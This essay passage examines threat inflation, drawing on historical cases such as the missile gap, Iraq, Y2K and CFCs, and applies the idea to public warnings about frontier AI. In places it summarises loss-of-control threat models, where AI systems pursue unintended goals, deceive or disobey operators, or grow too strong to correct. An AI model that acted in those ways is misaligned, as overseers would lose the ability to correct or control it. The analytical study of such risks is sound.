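# Threat inflation and public campaigns about frontier AI risk

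## What is threat inflation, and how can it be shown?

Threat inflation is an effort by influential people to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how governments win support for wars and military budgets. Writers on technology policy later applied it to cyberattacks and then to artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of the argument has been about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Scientists, campaigners and some of the people who build these systems warn that the technology could help criminals make weapons, escape human control, or even cause human extinction. Critics call these warnings threat inflation. To judge who is right, a reader needs to know what the charge means and what would prove it before turning to the facts about AI.

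The usual definition of threat inflation comes from *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer's (2009) edited collection of essays about American politics after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They define it as an effort by elites to create concern exceeding "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Elites here are people whom an audience has some reason to heed, such as officials, experts, executives and well-known campaigners. Scope is how much harm the speaker predicts and urgency is how soon, and a warning can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. Disinterested analysis means the best judgement available from people with no stake in the answer. That judgement must date from the time of the warning, because a careful forecast can turn out wrong and a careless one right.

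Scholars disagree about whether threat inflation has to be deliberate. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate. She uses "threat emphasis" for those who sincerely think a danger is massive and appeal to fear because they want something done about it. A chapter on American defence politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defines threat inflation more broadly, as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, even if the speaker doesn't lie. Its example is someone who warns a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies, without giving the odds of an avalanche on those slopes.

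The lower bar is more useful for AI because people can apply it without knowing what a campaigner was thinking. They can check whether she gave a probability along with her worst case, and whether she changed the claim when better evidence came in. Even by this standard, an analyst who weighs the evidence fairly and gets the answer wrong has not inflated the threat.

A sound warning can also look inflated afterwards if people acted on it. If engineers warn that a dam will fail and the town strengthens it, the dam may hold and people may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Testing that conclusion requires an estimate of what would have happened without the precautions. John Mueller and Mark Stewart tried this for the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States spent on homeland security after 2001. According to another Cato Institute essay, they found that the spending made sense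 only if there would otherwise have been 300 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing, which is hard to believe. The calculation changes, though, if the money also lowered the odds of one vastly larger attack, and defenders of warnings about AI make the same kind of argument.

Threat deflation is the reverse, an effort to keep concern below what disinterested analysis would justify. Some people seem to have strong incentives to deflate, though Rosenberg reports the view that hardly anyone does, since an official who spends too little on a danger suffers more for it than one who spends too much. Stangler's *Unanswered Threats*, a review of Randall Schweller's book of the same name, describes states whose domestic politics blinded them to a real rival. The Cato Institute chapter gives examples of when presidents play dangers down, such as when they want to cut the military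 budget or when they argue for a war and would rather not dwell on the risks of fighting it. An industry whose own product is the alleged danger has as strong a motive as any president to play it down.

### Four explanations

Thrall and Cramer's contributors explain threat inflation in four ways: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism.

Realism holds that states put power and security first because no higher authority exists to protect them. Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, describes this as the common ground of realism's several versions. A government cannot verify what a rival intends, so it plans for what the rival could do, and it overestimates the threat whenever the rival turns out to be peaceful. On this account, overestimates result from prudence under poor information and need not involve anyone misleading anyone.

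Explanations from domestic politics hold that leaders exaggerate threats to win votes or get money from a reluctant legislature, that factions trade support for one another's favourite threats, and that candidates compete to look tough. Cramer's 2002 thesis, *National security panics*, compared this account with two rivals by testing eight hypotheses on American alarms of 1950, 1960 and 1980. It found that domestic politics best explained the overestimates, although real uncertainty contributed in 1950.

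Psychologists study how the person estimating a threat can misjudge it. People tend to attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character and their own to circumstances, and they judge new dangers by the last one they remember. In their chapter of the book, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon describe "hawkish biases" towards suspicion and aggression, which make a threat look worse than it would to an objective observer. A writer in The American Prospect (2012) complained that critics of alarmism neglect this work and assume bad faith, which does occur but need not be the main cause.

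Constructivists argue that what people see as a threat depends on shared ideas about who "we" are and how "we" behave. An ally's missiles, for example, cause little alarm. David Rousseau, who co-wrote the volume's chapter on identity and power, works in this tradition. Norms matter as well as identities. Cramer argues in her chapter that a norm of "militarized patriotism" led Democrats who had doubts about invading Iraq to support the case for war anyway.

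Several of these causes can operate at once, but they leave different evidence. If poor information is the cause, estimates should fall as information improves. If politics is the cause, leaders will keep repeating a figure after their own experts have corrected it. If bias is the cause, even people with nothing to gain should overestimate the threat. In a 2011 review, Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, noted that the contributors disagreed about which cause had operated before the Iraq war. Some saw deliberate manipulation, while Jervis saw a plausible misreading that almost everyone shared. She also warned that a theory built largely on that one war may lead its users to find inflation too often.

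### Why a few who profit out-argue the many who pay

The Cato Institute chapter adds an economic mechanism, taken from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose that a programme against some danger costs $3 billion a year, that 300 million taxpayers pay for it equally, and that ten contractors share the money equally. Each taxpayer loses $10, which is too little to justify reading about the programme or campaigning against it. Each contractor gains $300 million and can afford experts, studies and lobbyists. The taxpayers rationally stay ignorant, and most of what they hear about the danger comes from people whose income depends on it.

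Information about foreign missiles or terrorist cells is expensive and often secret, so the agencies that fight a threat also supply most of the facts about it. They tend to promote threats that suit their existing skills, and they keep doing so after the danger has faded. This can happen without a conspiracy or even much dishonesty. An analyst who hopes for a government post, for example, writes about how best to fight a danger, not whether it is worth fighting.

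The theory also predicts when societies will do too little about a danger. According to the chapter, policy will be expensive and aggressive when a response would bring large benefits to a few people and spread its costs thinly. There will be little response when a few people would bear the costs and everybody would benefit slightly. When both benefits and costs are concentrated, two organised sides oppose each other and the debate is more balanced.

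AI does not fit neatly into one of these patterns. Strict rules on frontier systems would cost a handful of very rich companies a great deal and spread the benefits over everyone, which is the pattern that leads to neglect. But organisations that exist to warn about AI also have a concentrated interest, so Olson's logic does not justify assuming that their warnings are exaggerated. Cato has its own cause too, a smaller military and fewer wars, and its claims deserve the same suspicion.

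### From foreign policy to technology

Sociologists studied exaggerated fear long before anyone wrote about the selling of the Iraq war. Stanley Cohen's 1972 book on British youth gangs made "moral panic" a standard term for an episode in which the press, politicians and experts come to treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* gives the five features that the standard textbook looks for: concern, hostility towards the people blamed, consensus, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the panic starts suddenly and can end just as fast. He thinks the list omits the moral character of the reaction, which is essential to Cohen's idea.

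Moral panic and threat inflation both involve disproportion, which is the feature that critics attack. In *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), Slačálek objects that no science can determine how much concern is proportionate. If he is right without exception, the phrase "disinterested estimate" is meaningless. He is surely right that no measurement can tell people how much to mind a danger. But the number of attacks that took place last year can be counted, and a good deal of threat inflation consists of getting such facts wrong.

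In *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, apply Thrall and Cramer's definition to cybersecurity. They accept that the risks from criminals and hostile states are real, but object that talk of "cyber doom" came with almost no evidence that the public could verify. One influential report said that outsiders probed American defence computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins point out that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so the number of probes doesn't show how many intruders got in.

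Their colleague Adam Thierer said on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) that he was extending their analysis. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when the young use it. He thinks threat inflation is the rhetorical device most crucial to such panics. He breaks the typical argument into three steps: a situation is frightening, allowing the technology will bring it about, and therefore we must not allow it. He objects that the evidence for the link may be weak, other causes may explain the harm, people react differently, and a measure milder than a ban may be enough.

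These are good questions to ask of any warning. But Thierer goes too far when he treats appeals to fear as fallacies. "The building is on fire; if you stay you will burn; get out" has the same form as the arguments he criticizes, and it is excellent advice when the building is on fire. Whether such an argument is good depends on whether its premises are true.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, criticizes the critics of technology. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits him with the word criti-hype, for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's own claims about how powerful its product is. Belshaw comes to the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors. A critic who denounces Meta for controlling minds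 has believed the sales pitch, but treats the power it claims as a danger. Criti-hype differs from deliberate inflation in that the critic may be sincere. Vinsel also thinks it wastes effort. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of his 2024 essay, he faults researchers for studying hyped technologies that hardly anyone uses yet while present harms go unexamined. Vice interviewed him about criti-hype and talk of AI catastrophe, suspecting that people who say a technology could ruin us all are often selling something.

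### What the warnings about AI say

Public warnings about frontier AI describe two main routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people use AI systems to break into computer networks, make biological weapons or deceive on a large scale. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Either route could end in extinction, the outcome speakers name most often, though they connect it mostly with loss of control. "Existential risk" is a slightly broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "P(doom)" is a half-joking name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable.

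*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) collects some of the starkest examples. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that competence and the wrong goals would be enough for a superintelligent system to wipe people out, even if it never turned evil or conscious. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones, much as evolution does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a halt to all large training runs and for governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Weiss-Blatt et al. read an earlier essay of his as putting p(doom) at 100%.

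Weiss-Blatt and colleagues grant that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly. Their signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the costs of those controls. Whether an argument ignores costs is a fair test of it, but the other signs are mostly about style. A true warning can mention films, and a false one can be written as flatly as a government report, so these signs cannot show that a claim is exaggerated. Showing that requires comparing the claim with some standard.

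### A test of four questions

Four questions make the comparison possible.

1. What exactly did the speaker claim, and by when?
2. What did independent measurement show at that time?
3. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose?
4. Would the proposed remedy still be justified on a lower estimate?

In an invented case, the head of a security company tells a parliamentary committee in January that AI-assisted attacks will rise tenfold within the year, from 1,000 to 10,000. A university team with nothing to sell counted 500 attacks two years ago and 1,000 last year, and it expects the number to double again this year, to 2,000.

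Unlike many warnings, the claim can be checked because it gives a number and a date. The number is five times the independent forecast, but the claim mainly exaggerates how soon attacks will reach that level. If attacks keep doubling every year, they will reach 10,000 in about 3.3 years (the base-2 logarithm of 10), so the speaker may be right about the number but more than two years too early.

He sells protection against attacks, so he gains from alarm. That is a reason to check his figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is false. Evidence of inflation would be that he said "tenfold" when his company's own records showed a doubling, presented a remote worst case as the forecast, or was still saying "tenfold" in June after reading the university's count. Without such evidence, any error could be an honest one.

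Suppose that each attack costs its victim $50,000 on average, and the committee is considering two remedies, either of which would prevent half of the attacks. Compulsory security updates would cost $20 million a year, while a licensing scheme for AI developers would cost $150 million.

| | If attacks reach 10,000 | If attacks reach 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage with no remedy | $500 million | $100 million |
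| Damage that either remedy prevents | $250 million | $50 million |
| Net gain from security updates | $230 million | $30 million |
| Net gain from licensing | $100 million | a loss of $100 million |

The updates break even at 800 attacks, fewer than took place last year, so they are worth their cost on either estimate. The committee should therefore require them even if it does not trust the witness. Licensing breaks even at 6,000 attacks, so the case for it depends entirely on his figure. A law can be worth passing even when the warning used to support it is exaggerated.

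Claims about extinction are much harder to put through the test. There are no past human extinctions to count, and nobody can compare a p(doom) of 10% with a record of how often such estimates came true. Slačálek's objection is strongest here. The remedy question also becomes harder, because a loss that large can justify almost any expense even at a very small probability, and the same reasoning would apply to any imaginable catastrophe. The probability therefore needs evidence behind it. Researchers can measure the claims on which it rests: that AI systems will be able to do certain things by certain dates, that they already give real help to attackers, and that they deceive or disobey the people who run them. If a speaker gets these wrong in the same direction year after year, that is good reason to doubt the speaker's other claims.

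People also accuse others of "threat inflation" to win arguments. When Brito and Watkins made the accusation about cybersecurity, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), replied that their conclusions were wrong. Thierer and his co-authors oppose precautionary regulation of technology, so they too have something to gain when an audience finds a warning overblown, and the four questions apply to them as much as to Yudkowsky. The accusation can persuade people whether or not it is correct. In a 2012 debate, President Obama mocked his challenger Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. Rosenberg recounts that being seen to overstate the danger hurt Romney politically, but Russia annexed Crimea two years later.

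## How did earlier warnings about new threats turn out?

Few warnings about AI have had time to come true or fail, but many older warnings have. Critics usually call three of them inflated: the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Iraq's weapons in 2002–03, and the cyber catastrophe that American officials predicted around 2010. People still argue about two more, which concerned gene splicing and the year-2000 computer bug. A sixth, the 1974 warning that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, was right, and the companies that made the gases resisted it for more than a decade.

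### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) lowered the forecast to 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief accepted that range but expected 640 by mid-1963, while his colleagues expected 350 to 450.

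The agencies learned a good deal about the missile by monitoring its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were building or where. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file built around an internal review from 1968, includes a draft briefing in which the analyst Sherman Kent admitted that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the weapon was too important to pass over. They also reasoned that finding no missile sites did not prove there were none. This was reasonable when they could see so little of the country, but it meant that failing to find sites could hardly lower the forecast. In April 1960 a working group of military and intelligence analysts told the CIA's director that the Soviets had only one operational site, at their test range. The agencies' forecast was still much the same at the presidential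 election that November.

Satellite photographs showed that the agencies' forecast had been at least five times too high, and perhaps twenty. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, and even that turned out to be a little high. But the new pictures supported the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

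The Air Force stood to gain most from high estimates of the Soviet missile force, since it would get much of the money for the American response. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird note that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force. Opponents of President Eisenhower used the supposed missile gap against him, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged belief in it by boasting that missiles were being mass-produced. The Army and Navy had their own budgets to protect from the Air Force. In a 1960 estimate, they predicted about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted about 200. The lower figure was closer to the truth, but Bird and Bird find little evidence behind either, so the Army and Navy may have been less wrong only because a low estimate helped protect their budgets.

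The United States responded to the Soviet launches by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. But it was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

### Iraq's weapons

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) divides the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq into four claims: that Saddam Hussein would attack Americans whatever the risk to himself, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Hardly any of this was true, and Kaufmann argues that information available before the war was enough to refute nearly all of it.

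The nuclear claim mattered most and was among the weakest. Vice President Cheney said in 2002 that Iraq had restarted its programme and would have nuclear weapons "fairly soon". The CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for a weapon, and the British government thought it could not make one while sanctions lasted. Officials pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they said were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Analysts at the CIA and two government departments had already concluded that the evidence did not support this. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for centrifuges but a sensible number for artillery, and the tubes had the wrong coating for enrichment. The United States invaded in March 2003, after international inspectors had spent four months in Iraq and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

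The claim about chemical and biological weapons was more reasonable. Iraq had such weapons before 1991 and obstructed inspectors afterwards, and many experts thought it probably still had some. But officials exaggerated their certainty. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld said "we know where they are", although the Pentagon's intelligence agency had reported in 2002 that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons. Jervis's view that the war rested on a plausible misreading is fairly convincing for these weapons but weak for the nuclear ones.

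Officials who had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001 gained from the alarm. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that hoped to benefit from his fall, also gained. The American government paid for intelligence that the group's defectors supplied.

Kaufmann gives five reasons why open debate among politicians, journalists and experts failed to expose the weak claims for war with Iraq. First, the administration changed the question. For years the issue had been whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts agreed that it could. That agreement no longer helped opponents of the war once the issue became whether Saddam would attack Americans. Second, the White House controlled the secret evidence. It published part of an intelligence estimate in October 2002 but held back forty caveats and dissents. Third, it had more authority than its critics.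 In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52% to 36% that they would trust the administration over the inspectors. Fourth, the press and the opposition did little to counter these advantages. In two weeks of network news before the war, only 4% of the 393 people quoted were Americans who expressed doubts. Fifth, the attacks of September 11 had made people readier to believe the worst.

American support for invading Iraq rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% the following March. A year after the invasion, searches had found no weapons of mass destruction, but 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had had them. Scholars still disagree about why public debate failed before the war. Krebs and Kaufmann offered competing accounts in *Selling the Market Short* (2005), and Cramer argued in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the failure.

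Kaufmann also lists signs of threat inflation to look for in any debate. One is a series of worst-case claims about largely unrelated questions, since an honest analyst would expect some of the answers to be reassuring. Another is holding alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence. A third is circular reasoning, as when officials treated Saddam's hostility as proof that he had weapons and the weapons as proof of his hostility.

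### Cyber catastrophe

Warnings about cyberattacks were vaguer. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested in 2010 that such attacks could be almost as devastating as weapons of mass destruction. Others spoke of a "cyber Katrina", after the hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and in 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" with derailed trains and contaminated water. These speakers gave no probability or date.

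Brito and Watkins objected to the lack of public evidence for the cyber threat. They compared the campaign about it to the case for invading Iraq and to the "bomber gap", an earlier false alarm about Soviet aircraft. They thought that military contractors and agencies had an interest in playing up the fear. The policies that followed were modest compared with a war. The Pentagon set up a Cyber Command in 2010 and spending grew, but the Senate blocked the main cybersecurity bill of 2012.

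Serious attacks did follow. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. But no known cyberattack in the decade after Panetta's speech killed anywhere near as many people as Katrina. The warnings inflated the threat of mass death much more than the threat of financial damage. They gave no dates, so their defenders can still say the catastrophe is coming.

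### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that some of them worried that genes for cancer or drug resistance would cross between species and escape from the laboratory. They had no estimate of how likely this was. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until they knew more. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

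In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the rules at the end of the decade.

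Unlike the Air Force, the people who gave this warning were delaying their own research. But they also benefited, because scientists wrote most of the rules that would govern them, and companies were already interested in gene cloning. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the moratorium was a mistake, while others treat Asilomar as a model of foresight. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had the researcher Katja Grace check whether the success story was true and what it might teach people worried about AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

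The charge of threat inflation seems unfair here. The scientists said they did not know how large the danger was, proposed a pause while they found out, and loosened the rules when the findings were reassuring.

### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the two-digit year would get 39 in 1999 and minus 60 in 2000. Everyone agreed that the fault existed, but they disagreed about what it would do. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to failed power grids, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%.

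The consultants and software firms that sold repairs for the Y2K bug gained from the alarm about it. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the repairs. When 2000 arrived, the failures were few and mostly small. In one of the worse failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or whether there would have been none without them.

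### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs seemed ideal because they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland realised that this lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

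Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The theory that CFCs deplete ozone was sound, but estimates of the damage changed. American scientific panels predicted in 1976 that about 7% of ozone would eventually be lost, then raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory unproven and opposed early restrictions. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but little more happened for years. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* predicts this kind of delay when the costs of a remedy fall on a few companies.

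In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Earlier warnings had been too mild, and no model had predicted the loss, because none had included reactions on the ice particles in polar clouds. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC production, and soon afterwards agreed to end it. DuPont, which could sell substitutes, accepted a phase-out in 1988. The ozone layer is now recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

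### Judging a warning after people have acted on it

As with the strengthened dam, when nothing bad happens, we can sometimes tell whether the danger was small or the precautions worked, but only from other evidence.

Scientists understood the chemistry of the ozone layer well enough to calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, a team led by NASA estimated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The estimate comes from a model, but researchers had tested its main parts against the real atmosphere.

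Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States to prepare for the year-2000 bug, and they had few serious problems. This is good evidence that Americans overspent, but not proof, because these countries depended less on old computer systems and could install software that American firms had already repaired. Fixing bank records and hospital equipment was probably still worthwhile, but much of the other work probably was not.

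The NIH had strict rules for recombinant DNA experiments in 1976 but later loosened them. Laboratories then did a vast number of these experiments without causing the epidemics that people had feared. This is much stronger evidence against the original fear than the lack of accidents in 1976, which the strict rules may have prevented.

The analysts who revised the missile estimate in 1961 concluded that Soviet leaders had settled on a small force in about 1958, probably because their first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely. That counts against the argument that America's build-up deterred the Soviets from building more missiles. There is no similar evidence on whether defences prevented the predicted cyberattacks, because every rich country has spent heavily on cyber defence and much of what its defenders have stopped is secret.

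### What separated the cases

Three things strongly affected how these arguments went: whether anyone could measure the threat, whether outsiders could see the evidence, and whether people could undo the remedy if the warning proved wrong.

| Warning | Could anyone measure the threat? | Could outsiders see the evidence? | Could people undo the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles | Only once satellites could photograph the sites | No | They could cancel programmes but not recover the money |
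| Iraq's weapons | Yes for nuclear plants, with difficulty for the rest | They had the inspectors' reports but not the secret dissents | No |
| Cyber catastrophe | Past attacks, but not the predicted one | Very little of it | Mostly |
| Recombinant DNA | Not at first, but experiments could test it | Yes | Yes |
| Year-2000 bug | Yes, one program at a time | Mostly only the owners of each system | No, but the spending had a natural end |
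| CFCs | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes |

Measurements did the most to end these arguments. US intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles within months of getting good photographs, and the Antarctic ozone readings did more to persuade governments to act than a decade of competing models. The photographs did not persuade everyone, however. The Air Force, which had a stake in the estimate, still claimed in September 1961 that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers that summer.

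Open evidence helps, but the case of Iraq shows that it isn't enough. Inspectors reported publicly that they had found no nuclear programme, but most Americans trusted the White House more than the inspectors. Open evidence worked better for genetic engineering and ozone depletion, where people who doubted a claim could repeat the experiment or take the measurement themselves.

People should demand more proof for a remedy that is harder to undo. A pause in some experiments was easy to end, so a plausible worry was enough to justify it. An invasion cannot be undone. In March 2003 the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that disarming Iraq would take months, and waiting for him would have done little harm and might have prevented a war. With CFCs, waiting was the more dangerous choice, because companies could have resumed making them if the theory had failed, but CFCs already in the air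 stay there for fifty to a hundred years.

### Why famous false alarms give no base rate

People who doubt a new warning often list earlier ones that came to nothing. Common examples are the missile gap and the year-2000 bug, and AI sceptics add OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Such a list can't establish the base rate it is meant to suggest (the share of such warnings that turn out false), because its examples were chosen for being false.

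Famous warnings are a poor guide to how often warnings are right. In an invented example, experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are false alarms and 80 are sound. People remember 10 of the false alarms, because they make good stories, but only 5 of the sound warnings, because most of those lead to a dull repair. Two-thirds of the 15 famous warnings are therefore false, although the true share is one in five. The distortion can be just as strong in the other direction. Someone who collects ignored warnings, such as the engineers' objections before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, will conclude that people who raise alarms are nearly always right. The six cases above don't provide a rate either, since each is well known for what it illustrates.

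The lesson from earlier warnings also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Warnings about AI resemble those about the missile gap because they forecast the future abilities of a rival or a machine. They resemble those at Asilomar because some come from the scientists doing the work, and those about CFCs because a profitable industry makes the product. Each comparison suggests a different answer, and people can easily pick the one that suits their conclusion.

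To calculate a real base rate, someone would have to list warnings before knowing their outcomes, such as every warning about a new technology in ten years of testimony to Congress, and then check how each one turned out. Kaufmann asked for something similar in foreign policy. He thought nobody could tell from Iraq alone whether such failures were rare or normal, and he wanted scholars to compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at threat inflation across different kinds of government.

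## What follows from calling a technology unprecedented or too early to test?

People who warn about frontier AI often respond to a list of past false alarms in one of two ways. One is to say that AI is unprecedented, so the history of other technologies is a poor guide to it. The other is to say that the dangerous systems do not exist yet, so nobody can test the warning, and it may be too late by the time anyone can. Both answers can be right, but they also make a warning hard to check, which helps anyone who is exaggerating the risk.

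### The argument from novelty

Spelled out, the claim that AI is unprecedented has four steps:

1. Many earlier alarms about technology were false because people stayed in control of it and could repair what went wrong.
2. An AI system that outperformed people at nearly everything might take that control away.
3. So the record of false alarms tells us little about this one.
4. So governments should act on the warning.

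If AI could take control away from people, it is reasonable to set aside past warnings about other technologies. But that doesn't make the warning about AI right. Setting past warnings aside also excludes the sound ones, such as the one about CFCs, and leaves no estimate of the risk, which is different from a high estimate.

The argument is legitimate when the speaker names the new feature and explains how it removes whatever kept earlier harms small, as Molina and Rowland did with the inertness of CFCs. For AI, the proposed feature is that engineers would get no second chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can correct an AI system only while it is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, they argue, the engineers' methods have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they have tested.

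Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that power is a matter of degree. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances and developers can learn from the failures. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and wrote the essay to answer people who say their work will destroy the world.

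More facts about today's systems may not settle whether past technologies are a good guide to AI's risks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning in hundreds of conversations from the Lex Fridman podcast. In one, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. In another, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can recover from failures in cybersecurity but not from extinction. They agreed about what AI could currently do but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

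Someone who argues from comparisons can't also say that nothing in the past is relevant to AI. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced creatures who like ice cream. Both comparisons may be good, but people who use them can't reject other comparisons just because AI is unprecedented.

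### Too early to test, or too early to regulate

The second argument also has four steps:

1. The AI system that might kill everyone does not exist yet.
2. Weaker systems cannot show how it would behave, because they lack the power to do as much harm and their developers have trained them to seem friendly.
3. Once it exists, it may be too late to stop it.
4. So governments should act now unless doubters can show that it will be safe.

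Calling a technology unprecedented or too early to test shifts the burden of proof from the person making the claim to the doubter, who must show that something nobody can examine is safe. That can be fair if the harm would be irreversible and the proof would arrive only with the harm. It is much fairer if the person giving the warning also proposes a way to find out whether the technology is safe, as the biologists who paused gene splicing did. If no experiment could ever ease the concern, the person is asking for permanent restrictions on the basis of a theory.

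Opponents of regulation use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. They say that because the dangerous systems do not exist, nobody knows which rules would make them safe, and governments should wait until someone can point to a real harm. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous but concludes that there is "plenty of time" and that governments should deal with more urgent harms first. It cites slowing progress, a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence, and failures on tests that models have since passed. Brookings discloses that Meta, which builds frontier AI, is a donor, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

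The claim that there is plenty of time is a forecast, and it needs as much support as the claim that there is almost none. A lack of warning signs is reassuring only to the extent that signs would be likely if the danger were close. AI developers can examine their systems far more closely than American analysts could search for Soviet missiles, so when a thorough test finds no dangerous ability, that is evidence that the system lacks one. It is weaker evidence about the system that will replace it next year.

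### A rule for acting on a probability

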